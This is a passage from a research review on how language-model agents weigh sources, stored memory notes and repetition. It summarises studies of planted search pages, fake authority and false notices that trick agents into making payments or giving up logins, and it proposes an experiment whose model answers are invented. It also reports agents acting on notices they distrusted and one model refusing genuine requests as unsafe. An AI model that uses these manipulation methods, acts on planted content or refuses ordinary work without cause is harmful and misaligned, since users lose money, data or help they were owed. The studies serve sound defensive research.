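An agent's own earlier mistake can have a similar effect. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) collected wrong answers that four open-weight models had given to BrowseComp-Plus questions from prior knowledge. They then put each answer back into the conversation, with passages containing the right one. When the old answer appeared as a flat statement from the assistant, Nvidia's Nemotron was 16.1 points less accurate than with the passages alone. When the user insisted on the old answer and asked for confirmation, accuracy fell by 32.9 points. OpenAI's gpt-oss lost 12.6 points when the user insisted, more often because it declined to answer than because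 it repeated the mistake. Because the study used only questions that the models had got wrong, it doesn't show whether models generally trust their earlier work too much.

In a smaller test with about 25 questions, Nemotron and Qwen3.5 could search for themselves. Placing a page with the answer at the top of the first results often didn't help because the agents didn't open it. Putting the decisive passage directly into the context raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron, compared with a neutral passage. In 19 of 51 runs, Nemotron still kept searching until its budget ran out and gave no answer.

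### What happens to a remark in memory

Long tasks produce more text than an agent can easily keep in its context, so many systems store notes and retrieve them later. Software such as mem0 and LangMem uses a language model to turn conversations into short statements of fact. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) examined how this rewriting affects weak claims.

In one test, a user complained about a broken coffee machine and mentioned in passing that Alice had "made admin last Friday". The stored note read "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026." It left out that the information came from one user's aside. Both products turned all five remarks that Kwon tried into similarly confident notes.

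Kwon describes this as turning hedged hearsay into fact, but the five remarks were casual and unhedged, and a couple were quite firm. This test therefore shows the products removing the record of who made a claim, rather than doubt about it. Better evidence comes from Zep, a memory product that tries to reconcile new information with old. Zep turned a rumour of a promotion into a flat statement for 11 of 12 people, and did the same to all 12 claims attributed to someone else. It made no flat statement from the 12 claims that someone was "probably" an admin.

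Kwon then tested what agents do with such notes. Five models controlled access to files and had to grant, deny or escalate each request from Alice. Her real clearance was low, but a note in the prompt described her as an admin. When the note was a flat statement, every model granted all the requests that an admin could make, which were 81% of the total. When the note included "probably", the two Claude models granted none and the others granted 24% to 40%. "Reportedly" made little difference, as four models treated it exactly like a flat statement and Llama 3.1 70B still granted 68%.

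Kwon concludes that agents respond to confident phrasing and not to the source, but the evidence that they ignore the source is limited. Citing a forged "system of record" could not make the models grant more, because they had already granted everything the bare statement covered. Attributing the claim to a user could have made them grant less, and it did so substantially in Claude Haiku 4.5, which granted 47%.

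The agents' behaviour was also fairly reasonable, since they were told to decide by clearance and the note was their only information about it. Kwon accepts that granting these requests would be correct in a system designed to trust stored clearances. The more serious failure is in the note, which gives the agent no way to see how weak the basis for it is.

Notes can mislead an agent even when no one has made a false claim. Kwon also wrote conversations in which Alice really had been an admin but later lost the role. When the same conversation mentioned the change, both mem0 and LangMem updated their notes, and the agent granted none of 16 requests. When it didn't, the notes still listed her as an admin, and the agent granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. These rates come from only four conversations per condition, but they illustrate a general weakness of stored facts,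 which can go out of date with no sign that they have.

Labelling a note "unverified" did not work reliably. With notes from mem0, it reduced improper grants from 72% to between 28% and 52%. An instruction not to trust the note made every model escalate every request, even when the note was correct. Telling the memory system to preserve hedges and attributions worked better. It cut improper grants from 45% to 10%, and agents still acted on statements that had been confident from the start. Three of the models were given a reliable directory to check, and they made the correct decision every time. Preserving hedges would not protect against a confident lie, though, and a second source helps only if it doesn't share the error.

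### Does a summary keep the weight of the evidence?

A note can record a conclusion without recording how much evidence supports it. One head in two coin tosses and 32 in 64 both suggest a 50% chance of heads, but the next few tosses should change the first estimate much more. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models revise an estimate more when it rests on less evidence.

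They call the number of new observations that a belief is worth its weight, w. If m new tosses arrive, then, ignoring a small correction for the starting assumption:

new estimate = (w × old estimate + m × share of heads in the new tosses) / (w + m)

A model that has seen 64 coin tosses, half of them heads, and then sees 16 more with 12 heads should raise its estimate of the chance of heads from 50% to 55%. If it treats the old evidence as worth 9 tosses, the estimate rises to 66%. If it treats the old evidence as worth 151, the estimate rises only to about 52%.

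Li and colleagues gave nine open-weight models either a full record of 64 coin tosses or a summary with the exact number of heads and tails. Both contain the same evidence for this task, so each should carry the weight of 64 tosses. Across the models and two ways of asking the question, the full record carried the weight of 20 to 53 tosses, and the summary 9 to 151. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

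The difference remained when a model's current estimates from the record and the summary were almost identical. After 16 new tosses, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the estimate based on the record in four of six models. In Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate based on the record moved 2.5 times as far as the one based on the summary. A developer who checks only that the summary and the record lead to the same answer would miss this. No fixed adjustment would correct the error, because its direction differs between models.

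Written reasoning largely solved the problem. When they reasoned first, three of the models wrote out the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. They then gave the evidence a weight of 58 to 67 tosses, whether it came as a summary or as a record. If a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong count. Among newer commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record.

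Coin tosses are much simpler than web pages, and the summaries were in the prompt rather than in a separate memory. Research notes are probably harder to use well, because they rarely state how many independent observations support a claim. If a note records only that a claim is probably true, the agent cannot work out from it whether one page or ten separate investigations supported the claim.

### Beliefs over a long session

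Earlier reading and conversation stay in an agent's context and can affect its later answers. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views before and after a long task. In some tasks, another model debated them or tried to persuade them about moral dilemmas and safety questions. In others, the models read up to 80,000 words of political writing or used a research agent to look into the same topics.

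Ten rounds of debate changed 54.7% of GPT-5's stated positions and 24.9% of Claude Sonnet 4's. One-sided persuasion changed up to 72.7% of GPT-5's. Reading changed fewer, from 6.7% in gpt-oss to 27.2% in Grok 4, and research changed fewer still, from 1.7% in GPT-5 to 10.8% in Grok 4. Part of the gap between debate and reading may come from the topics, since the conversations covered moral and safety issues and the reading covered politics. The lowest rates may just be ordinary variation between runs.

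The small changes in stated positions after research are somewhat reassuring, but they don't show everything that changed in the models' behavior. Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which choosing one tool over another implied a political stance. After research, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 9.5% of its stated positions but 23.6% of these choices. In the persuasion tests, stated positions changed mostly in the early rounds, while choices kept changing as the conversation went on. A developer who monitors an agent only by asking for its opinion could miss some of these changes.

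These changes are not necessarily errors, since the questions had no agreed answers and a model that reads a good argument may be right to reconsider. Geng and colleagues show that a model's views change as text accumulates, but distinguishing justified revision from drift requires questions with known answers and a record of what evidence arrived at each turn. *BeliefShift* (2026), a benchmark for long conversations, includes tests meant to distinguish the two.

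## Do these effects appear on the web, and do they change what agents do?

Some search agents readily recommend products because of planted web pages, while others almost never do. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 44 requests for advice on health, finance, law and consumer technology. When an agent searched, a program returned saved Google results. In six versions of each request, the program replaced the top result or the top three with pages promoting a product or service. In a seventh version, it left the results unchanged.

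Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended what the planted pages promoted. GPT-5.4-mini did so in 0.8% of the manipulated searches and Gemini 3 Flash in 31.4%. The average for all 13 models was 13.4%. These rates apply only if planted pages reach the top of the results, so they don't measure how often people who use search agents get bad advice.

Text hidden in a page's code rarely worked. On average, one page posing as an authority succeeded 14.2% of the time, three pages that seemed to agree independently 24.8%, and three that cited one another 37.2%. In all ten non-Gemini models, the pages that cited one another did at least as well as the ones that seemed independent. This looks like double counting, but the pages that cited one another also relied more on an apparent authority, which may explain some of their success.

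### Copies, extra sources and rank

Chen and colleagues tested repetition and order more directly, but only in Gemini 3 Flash. Showing it two or three copies of one page barely changed how often it recommended the product. When the pages appeared to come from different sources, the rate rose from 39% with one page to 55% with two and 77% with three. Moving the three pages to the middle or bottom of the results had no detectable effect. The experiment did not vary assertiveness.

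The copies repeated an institutional page while the separate sources mixed several kinds of page, so the two sets differ in page type as well as in repetition. The experimenters designed the pages to look like independent confirmation, so the rise from 39% to 77% is not clearly a mistake.

Rank mattered much more in Xiao and Yu's synthetic searches, where agents had to choose a few documents to open. In this test of 44 requests, the search tool returned the text of most pages with the results, so agents could read them without choosing. That may be why rank mattered less, although a test this small could also miss a modest effect.

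Chen and colleagues tested a prompt that told agents to scrutinise and cross-check sources. It reduced bad recommendations in all three models they tried, from 31.4% to 24.6% in Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% in MiniMax M2.7. When they ran the three models inside OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, with its default settings, Gemini became 31.8 percentage points more likely to follow a single page posing as an authority, while the other two became less likely to. Testing a model alone may therefore be a poor guide to how a product built on it will behave.

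A model can also resist planted pages by being too suspicious. When users asked for an OpenClaw add-on and the search results were genuine, Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer in any of ten cases, and in eight it rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons as fake or unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini gave a sensible answer in all ten, but it also recommended a nonexistent add-on in all ten cases where planted pages promoted one.

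### Do models discount unreliable outlets?

Real web pages often come from outlets that a model knows something about from training. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 models, the newest being GPT-5, use that knowledge. They asked each model questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973. They then told the model that a named news site had given a particular figure, which was either correct or wrong by a factor of two or three, and asked again. The 132 sites varied in popularity and in reliability, which was measured by a score combining several existing ratings.

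The models barely distinguished reliable sites from unreliable ones. When two sites gave the same figure for the same question, models changed their answer more for the more reliable site only 51% to 52% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The size of the change was almost unrelated to a site's popularity (correlation of 0.07) or reliability (0.03). Larger and newer models were better at accepting figures that brought their answers closer to the truth, but no better at favouring reliable sites.

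This study doesn't isolate any of the three cues, because each claim appeared once and in the same wording. Its 299 human participants read descriptions of three rules, such as changing an answer more for a reliable source, and most agreed that models should follow them. They didn't take the test themselves, so the study doesn't show whether people would do better than the models.

When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked the models to rate each site's reliability before answering again, the amount they changed their answers had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings. The correlation with the published scores was only 0.089, partly because the models' ratings were only moderately accurate. A model might have a reason to ignore a site's reputation here, since an outlet that publishes misleading political stories may still copy a survey figure correctly, but these models behaved differently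 once they were asked to rate the sites. Like the models that could identify the better source in the scenarios by Zhang and colleagues, they mostly didn't use what they knew about the sources until they were prompted to.

### Favourite outlets and shops

Source names have a much stronger effect when a model has to choose between items. Khan, Amani and colleagues (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026) asked 12 models which of two news stories had higher journalistic standards. The stories had the same content but were attributed to different outlets, and the experiment controlled for order. Several models, mainly the larger ones, consistently favoured some outlets. They also preferred some research venues to others, and these preferences varied sensibly with the subject. Models chose the medical journal NEJM 96% of the time for health papers and 19% of the time for computer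 vision papers.

A name can be reasonable evidence of quality, but some of the preferences were hard to justify. Models judged an outlet differently depending on whether the prompt gave its age or its founding year, though both give the same information.

Khan and colleagues then used real coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that presents left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles side by side. Swapping the outlets' names between articles noticeably changed which articles the models chose. Most models favoured articles labelled as coming from left-leaning or centrist outlets, even when the text came from a right-leaning outlet. Telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce this preference and sometimes strengthened it.

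In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tested agents that ran their own searches. Twelve models handled 4,822 requests for products, hotels or research papers, and each search returned up to ten real results. Another model judged which of the user's requirements each item met, without seeing its source site. Song and colleagues compared items from different sites that met the same requirements, and rotated the results so that every item appeared in every position.

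All 12 models favoured some sites and avoided others, and they largely agreed on which. These preferences could outweigh a better match to the request. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent chose only one of the two. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from an avoided site, the typical agent chose the worse item 68% of the time. This fell to 2% when the sites were reversed, and was 19% when the agent had no clear preference between them.

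The items may also have differed in ways the list of requirements missed, so these figures don't measure the effect of the name alone. In a more controlled test, the researchers kept the items the same and swapped the site names and addresses. Every model chose the same item more often when it appeared under a favoured name. The increase was 19 to 65 percentage points for products, 2 to 24 for hotels and 9 to 21 for papers, though a few of the hotel results could be due to chance.

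In the real search results, hiding names and addresses weakened the average preference for favoured sites by 5.8 points and the average aversion to avoided sites by 5.9. With names and addresses visible, the median preference among the most common sites was 15 points and the median aversion was 18. The comparison is rough because the averages cover more sites, but it suggests that differences between the items other than their names and addresses account for a good part of the preferences and aversions in ordinary searches.

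Agents seem to use a site's name to fill in missing information. When a result gave no price, some justified choosing a favoured shop by saying that it usually had low prices. Adding the same acceptable price to both products made five models choose the favoured shop less often, by 2.8 to 28.3 points. Telling the models that the site had nothing to do with the price made almost no difference. Telling them that the other shop was usually cheap lowered the rate by 7.4 to 22.5 points, but this replaces one assumption with another that may be false.

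Training can create such a preference. Song and colleagues trained three small models on pairs of products in which an invented shop had the better product 80% of the time. After training, the models chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time when the products were equally good. A shopper with the same experience might do the same, but the habit becomes a fault when the agent can see that the other product is better.

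Neither study isolates the effect of assertiveness, repetition or order. Both balanced the position of the items so that order would not distort the effect of the name.

### Acting on a notice the model distrusts

An agent's judgment of a source protects the user only if it affects what the agent does. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five models 196 false notices, each paired with a genuine one from the same fictional organisation. Of the false notices, 79 were designed to obtain payments or login details, and 117 gave wrong information about logistics such as schedules and locations. Each model first rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7. A user then asked the model to do what the notice required, using simulated tools for payments, messages, web forms and calendars.

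The four open-weight models carried out 93% to 99% of the requests based on false logistics notices. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash refused every false request for payments or login details, but it acted on 48% of the false logistics notices even though it had rated them only 1.7 on average.

The first four columns of figures show the percentage of false notices that each model acted on, and the last two show the percentage of genuine requests it completed. The model gave a rating before acting in every column except the first. The warning was a short message about misinformation.

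| Model | No rating first | Rating first | Rated 3 or lower | With warning | Genuine, no warning | Genuine, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98 | 75 | 63 | 53 | 96 | 78 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 91 | 83 | 73 | 79 | 99 | 97 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 97 | 72 | 67 | 52 | 99 | 92 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 48 | 29 | 27 | 7 | 89 | 48 |

Acting on a distrusted notice can be reasonable. The models could not check most of the logistics claims, and the user, who might know the organisation, had asked for the action directly. Kanaan and colleagues also counted an action as harmful whether or not the model warned the user about it.

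Obedience to the user explains much of the gap between ratings and actions, but not all of it. In another test, users only forwarded the notice and asked the model to handle it appropriately. Harmful actions fell to 54% of their earlier level, and completion of genuine requests fell by a similar proportion. The models still acted on 27% of the false notices they rated 3 or lower, down from 67%. Making notices look more like scams lowered their ratings by almost a point but reduced harmful actions by only 4.8 percentage points.

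Asking models for a rating also changes the behaviour that the rating is supposed to predict. When they were not asked, the models acted on false notices 15 points more often on average. The increase was 27 points for payments and login details and 7 for logistics, where most models had little room to get worse. Being asked for a rating is a hint that the notice may be false. The rating also stays in the model's context, and a model that has just written "2 out of 7" may be less likely to make the payment. Reminding models of their rating cut harmful actions by another 16 points, which suggests that having the rating in view helps prevent them, although the reminder was also a further hint.

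A deployed agent is seldom asked such a question before it acts, so a test that includes one can make the agent look safer than it is. A defence that Kanaan and colleagues tried also looked more effective when a rating came first. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse false notices and compared it with a version trained only on genuine ones. With a rating first, the rate of harmful responses to real-world scams and false claims was 27% for the refusal-trained version and 97% for the other. Without a rating, the rates were 71% and 98%, and the results varied widely between training runs.

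The warning had a different cost. It made Gemini much safer, but Gemini then completed barely half of the genuine requests.

*Beyond Belief* doesn't isolate any of the three cues either. But it is a reason to be cautious about the many experiments that measure what a model says about a claim, because a cue that changes a model's stated confidence may hardly change its actions.

### Chatbots and networks of coordinated sites

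The audits closest to ordinary use put questions to public chatbots. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, examined claims spread by Pravda, a pro-Kremlin network. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* describes the network as having 150 web domains and publishing about 3.6 million articles. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time.

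According to a copy of the report in the AI Incident Database, NewsGuard tested 15 false claims with innocent, leading and malign prompts and collected 450 responses. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55% of them, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no real answer in 18.22%.

In *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), NewsGuard reported a 24% failure rate for claims from the same network, counting non-answers as failures. Counted the same way, the March rate is about 52%. The difference could reflect better chatbots or a different choice of claims.

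An independent study found far fewer failures. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, running each prompt four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. The two audits aren't directly comparable, because Alyukov and colleagues tested fewer chatbots and took only five of their prompts from NewsGuard. Their 416 answers also cover only 13 questions.

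Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts or its rules for classifying answers, that it used obscure prompts, and that it confused repeating a claim with flagging it as false. NewsGuard did report debunks separately, but without the classification rules, outsiders cannot check how it treated answers that partly repeated a claim and partly debunked it.

They argue that the main problem is data voids, which are subjects that reputable sources barely cover. The 34 answers that cited Pravda came almost entirely from prompts about obscure details. Only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim backed it with a visible link to the Pravda network.

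However, data voids can make deliberate flooding more effective. Riddle, an online journal about Russia, argues that the study doesn't contradict NewsGuard's broader finding, because propaganda is especially effective where reliable information is scarce. Alyukov and colleagues respond to a version of this argument that a campaign aimed at data voids would concentrate on niche subjects, whereas Pravda republishes pro-Kremlin material of every kind. But a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many data voids without aiming at them.

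None of these audits isolates the effect of assertiveness, repetition or order. Suppose a chatbot repeats a false claim that appears only on 20 sites in one network. Seeing 20 copies may have made the chatbot more likely to repeat the claim, or one copy may have been enough because no other page contradicted it. The network's pages may have ranked so high that the chatbot read nothing else. The chatbot may also have accepted the premise of a leading question, or learned the claim in training and answered without searching. In the independent audit, each chatbot chose whether to search, as Alyukov and colleagues explain in their *Additional methodological details appendix*.

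An experimenter could separate these causes only by removing 19 of the copies, adding a page that rebuts the claim, or reordering the results, and then asking again. An outside auditor can't do this with a public chatbot's search engine. The number of copies alone is a poor guide, since copying is also common in ordinary news. With a log of the pages the chatbot retrieved before it answered, an auditor could at least check whether any came from the network and whether any contradicted the claim.

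## How can one experiment measure all three effects?

Most studies so far varied one cue at a time, each with its own models and questions. Their results can't show whether a particular model is influenced more by tone, repetition or order, because the effects may differ in size for reasons unrelated to the cue. An experiment that varies all three cues on the same questions can make that comparison. If the prompt also describes the sources completely, the experimenter can check each answer against the exact posterior. The example experiment here borrows its parts from published studies, but the question and the model answers in its tables are invented.

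### Twelve prompts about one invented fact

The question is which town holds the Marrowlin archive, Teskar or Orvale. All three names are made up, so a model can't answer from prior knowledge. One report names Teskar, which is candidate A, and either one or three reports name Orvale, which is candidate B. The prompt begins with these rules:

- Before anyone inquires, the two towns are equally likely.
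- A clerk who makes an inquiry names the right town 65% of the time, whichever town it is.
- Clerks inquire separately, and their mistakes are unconnected.
- A person who copies a report makes no inquiry and would have copied it whatever it said.
- Coin tosses decided how certain each original report sounds and which town's reports come first.
- No other reports exist.

Without these rules, the calculation would not be valid. For example, if three clerks had consulted the same register, one error in it could have misled them all. The last rule excludes clerks who inquired but whose findings the prompt omits. *Split the Labor* (2026) proposes combining sources by adding their log-odds, and it gives even a silent source a term, which counts against the claim.

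The prompt also lists where each report came from. As Bara's proof showed, the correct answer can differ for the same reports depending on their origins, so without this list there would be no single correct answer.

The experimenter now varies three features of the support for B. The wording is either hedged ("The Marrowlin archive may be in Orvale") or assertive ("The Marrowlin archive is in Orvale"). The support consists of one report, three copies (an original and two reports that repeat it) or three independent reports. Either A's report or the support for B comes first. Two wordings, three kinds of support and two orders make 12 conditions. The table gives the correct probability of B, in percent, for each condition.

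| Support for B | Hedged, B first | Hedged, A first | Assertive, B first | Assertive, A first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Three copies | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Three independent reports | 77.5 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 77.5 |

One report for each town leaves the odds even, and copies don't change them. With three independent reports for B and one for A, one of the reports for B cancels the report for A, and the other two raise the probability of B to 77.5%, as in the earlier 65% example. Tone and order make no difference because coin tosses decided both.

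A's report is hedged for half of the invented questions and assertive for the other half, so the rule about coin tosses describes it accurately too. Its tone stays the same across all 12 prompts about one question, so A's tone can't explain a difference between those prompts.

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) used a similar design, with reports that were right 65% of the time and an exact posterior for every prompt. Its reports could also be partly dependent, whereas the reports here are either copies or fully independent.

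### Four differences

Each effect is a difference between average answers in matched conditions:

tone effect = P(B) with assertive wording − P(B) with hedged wording

order effect = P(B) with B first − P(B) with A first

copy effect = P(B) with three copies − P(B) with one report

confirmation effect = P(B) with three independent reports − P(B) with one report

Repetition needs two measures because a model can err by counting copies as new evidence or by failing to count independent reports. The correct effect of independent confirmation is 27.5 percentage points, while the effects of copying, assertiveness and order should all be zero. A positive order effect means primacy, where the model gives more weight to the source it encounters first.

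Suppose that a model gives these answers (invented, in percent):

| Support for B | Hedged, B first | Hedged, A first | Assertive, B first | Assertive, A first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 48 | 40 | 62 | 54 | 51 |
| Three copies | 64 | 56 | 78 | 70 | 67 |
| Three independent reports | 66 | 58 | 80 | 72 | 69 |

The model's tone effect is 14 points and its order effect is 8. Its confirmation effect is 18 points and its copy effect is 16, so it gives independent reports only slightly more weight than copies, which is too little for the reports and too much for the copies. Without the copy effect for comparison, the confirmation effect might look like a reasonable if cautious response to new evidence.

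A test with only one of the two kinds of repetition would miss this. The next table shows why, using averages for four more invented models.

| Invented model | One report | Three copies | Three independent | Copy effect | Confirmation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs correctly | 50 | 50 | 77.5 | 0 | 27.5 |
| Counts every report | 50 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Ignores repetition | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
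| Distrusts copies | 50 | 35 | 77.5 | −15 | 27.5 |

A test with only copies makes a model that ignores repetition look perfect, and a test with only independent reports does the same for a model that counts every report. The difference in effect between copies and independent reports can't reveal either model's mistake, because it is zero for both, even though their mistakes are opposite.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, ran this kind of check on two small models that they had trained with exact posteriors. They kept a report's author and content the same and changed only whether the prompt described it as a relay of an earlier observation or as a new one. This should have clearly changed the answers, but they shifted by only about 3% of the correct amount in one model and 7% in the other. Adding training for consistent answers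 across matched prompts raised these figures to 78% and 77%. The models still responded to new observations about as accurately as before, so they had not become less sensitive to relays simply by ignoring all further reports.

### Conditions in which the cues matter

A model that answered 50% to everything would be exactly right in 8 of the 12 conditions. It would show no tone, order or copy effect, so only the confirmation effect would distinguish it from a model that weighs sources correctly. The experiment therefore needs some conditions in which tone and order are informative.

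For tone, the experimenter replaces the coin-toss rule. The new rule states that clerks use the two wordings equally often, and that they are right 75% of the time when they sound certain and 55% of the time when they hedge. They are still right 65% of the time overall. An assertive report now multiplies the odds by 3 and a hedged one by about 1.22. With one report for each town, the correct probability of B is:

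| A's report | B hedged | B assertive |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50% | 71% |
| Assertive | 29% | 50% |

The correct tone effect is now 21 points, whichever tone A's report has. A model with a tone effect of 14 points under both rules has a fixed habit, while one with an effect of 0 points under the first rule and 21 under the second is using the rule.

To test the effect of order, the experimenter shows the model two dated reports from the same clerk. The later one withdraws the earlier one, explaining that the clerk had asked about a different archive by mistake, and names the other town. The withdrawn report provides no evidence, so the model should give B a probability of 65% if the later report names B and 35% if it names A. The experimenter also varies which report appears first in the prompt, which should not change the answer. This distinguishes a model that follows corrections from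 one that follows whatever it read last.

Combining these conditions with both orders on the page adds eight prompts to the original 12. An experimenter could also run the original 12 without the coin-toss rule. Those prompts would have no exact posterior, but the results would show how much the model relies on tone and order when nobody has told it whether they are informative.

### Making sure that only the cue changes

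Three reports take up more space than one, so an apparent copy effect could be an effect of length or of the number of items. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026), splitting the same content into more records increased its influence by 10 to 33 percentage points. Its influence also increased in all 16 comparisons when every prompt had six slots. The Marrowlin prompts can each use four slots. When B has only one report, the two middle slots hold unrelated reports, such as the opening hours of an invented museum, in sentences of the same length.

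However, filler can have its own effect. In Ni's experiment, unrelated sentences made a misleading note less persuasive. The experimenter should also run the one-report prompts without filler, at least for some questions. If the answers differ, the experimenter can't treat the filler as neutral and should report the copy effect both with and without it.

The wording of copies and independent reports must also match. If the copies were identical and the independent reports differed in wording, a model that responds to varied wording would seem to understand provenance. So in both conditions, all three reports use the same sentence for half of the questions and three different sentences for the other half. Only the list of origins shows which reports are copies. Shao and colleagues varied wording in a similar way, replacing one report with a new report, an exact copy or a paraphrase. Two of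 the models they tested, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, responded to new reports by almost exactly the right amount and treated copies and paraphrases alike.

A model can favor one invented name over another. The experimenter therefore runs every prompt again with the towns swapped, so that Teskar becomes candidate B, and averages the two results. If the prompt labels the options with letters, those need swapping too. Fitch excluded word pairs for which the model's built-in preference for one word exceeded odds of about 7 to 1. One combination of the results from Fitch's four versions of each prompt should also be unaffected by any expected bias, so a value far from zero indicated a flaw in the materials. Fitch removed one word pair because of this check and another because one of its words took up two tokens.

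Three baselines show how the model answers with no reports or only one. It should answer 50% with no reports, 65% with only B's report, and 35% with only A's report. A model that answers 90% after B's report alone gives single reports too much weight, which should be considered when interpreting its answers to the 12 prompts. Without any report, the models that Metales and colleagues tested accepted at most 1% of the false claims about invented people, so nearly all the acceptance in their main results depended on the reports.

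The result should not depend on a single phrasing, because the size of an order effect can vary about fivefold with wording. The experimenter might use four versions of the prompt, preferably written by different people, each for a quarter of the questions. Ni used two further versions by a writer who had not seen the original, and settled the wording of one before looking at any of its results. Even so, the phrases that introduced the speaker were identical in both, so separately written prompts can still share features.

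Finally, a short program should read each finished prompt and calculate the correct probability from the text alone. Huang, Liu and colleagues did this for all the main prompts in their test. If the program can't calculate it, the prompt is missing information, and it would be unfair to blame the model for a wrong answer.

### Did the model notice?

A model with a large copy effect may have failed to identify the reports as copies, or it may have identified them and counted them anyway. The experimenter can separately ask the model questions that have definite answers: how many clerks made an inquiry that led them to name Orvale, whether confident wording goes with accuracy under the prompt's rules, and which of two dated reports is later.

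They belong in separate conversations, as in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Asking first could work as a hint, just as asking for a credibility rating made agents less likely to act on false notices.

A wrong answer to such a question suggests that the model misread the prompt, in which case clearer labels might help. If the model answers correctly but still shows a large copy effect, that suggests it had the information and didn't use it, just as many models failed to use the accuracy records they could identify. But a model that can identify the copies when asked may not have done so while answering the main question.

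### Which answer to record

The simplest outcome to measure is the town the model names, which is also what a user would act on. But written answers can exaggerate small shifts in probability and hide large ones. In 8 of the 12 conditions the evidence is exactly balanced, so even a tiny tone effect could flip every answer. With three independent reports, a tone effect of 20 points might flip none. Counting only written answers could therefore lead an experimenter to conclude that independent confirmation protects a model against confident wording, when it only moved the model further from the point where its answer would change.

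Schuster and colleagues avoided this problem by using the probability that the model assigns to each answer token instead of its written answers. But these probabilities aren't necessarily the model's estimate of how likely B is. A model that has learned to name the more likely town should put nearly all its probability on the word "Orvale" once the evidence favours Orvale by 77.5% to 22.5%, so a token probability of 99% would not be a mistake. Token probabilities are useful for comparing matched prompts that should produce the same answer, as with tone and order, but they are a poor measure of whether the model's estimate has reached 77.5%.

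For that, the experimenter can ask the model to write down the probability that the archive is in Orvale. The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and what turned out to be true (1 or 0). If the correct probability is b and the model states q, then:

expected Brier score = b × (1 − b) + (q − b)²

Lower scores are better. The first part is the uncertainty that even a perfect reader faces, and the second is the amount that the model's error adds. After three copies, b is 0.5, and a perfect reader has an expected score of 0.25. A model that counts the copies as independent and states 77.5% has an expected score of about 0.326. Squaring hides the direction of the error, so the four effects are still needed to show what went wrong.

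Comparisons between conditions also depend on the scale. Suppose that assertive wording always multiplies the odds of B by 1.5. That raises a 50% probability to 60%, a gain of 10 points, and a 77.5% probability to about 84%, a gain of about 6. Tone would seem to matter less when the evidence is strong, even though the two changes are equal in log-odds. The experimenter should therefore use log-odds to test whether one cue changes the effect of another, and percentage points to describe the results to readers.

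Log-odds are infinite when the stated probability is 0% or 100%. Shao and colleagues replaced such extreme values with a fixed limit, and their main conclusions did not change when they repeated the analysis with a more extreme limit.

The three measures can disagree, so it is worth recording all of them where possible. If tone changes the token probabilities but not the stated probabilities, the model may be calculating correctly when asked for a number but favouring confident wording when asked for a name. An agent could then still choose the wrong page or action.

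### Letting the model decline

When the evidence is balanced, refusing to choose is sensible, so the naming question should have a third option, such as "The reports do not favour either town". This option should appear in every position among the answers across trials.

Models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer when given that option. Schuster and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with the added choice "Can't be answered". The records never contained enough information to settle the question. Before the models saw any source labels, Qwen2.5-32B gave this option an average probability of 59.4%, and the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2 gave it 0.2%. Eleven of the 13 models still ranked the types of source in the same order as when they had to choose, so forcing a choice had not created the preferences in that experiment.

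The experimenter should count refusals separately. Treating them as rejections of B would make a cautious model look resistant to tone, just as GLM-5's refusals made its order effect look small in the search experiment. The experimenter should also keep a separate count of outputs that never reach an answer. If these are more common after assertive reports, leaving them out could distort the tone effect, so the experimenter should also calculate the effect twice, once counting every unfinished answer for B and once counting every one against B.

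### How many questions?

One question about an archive can't show much, because a model may respond unusually to questions about archives. The experimenter therefore writes many similar questions, each with its own invented names and its own full set of prompts. A "world" is one question together with its prompts.

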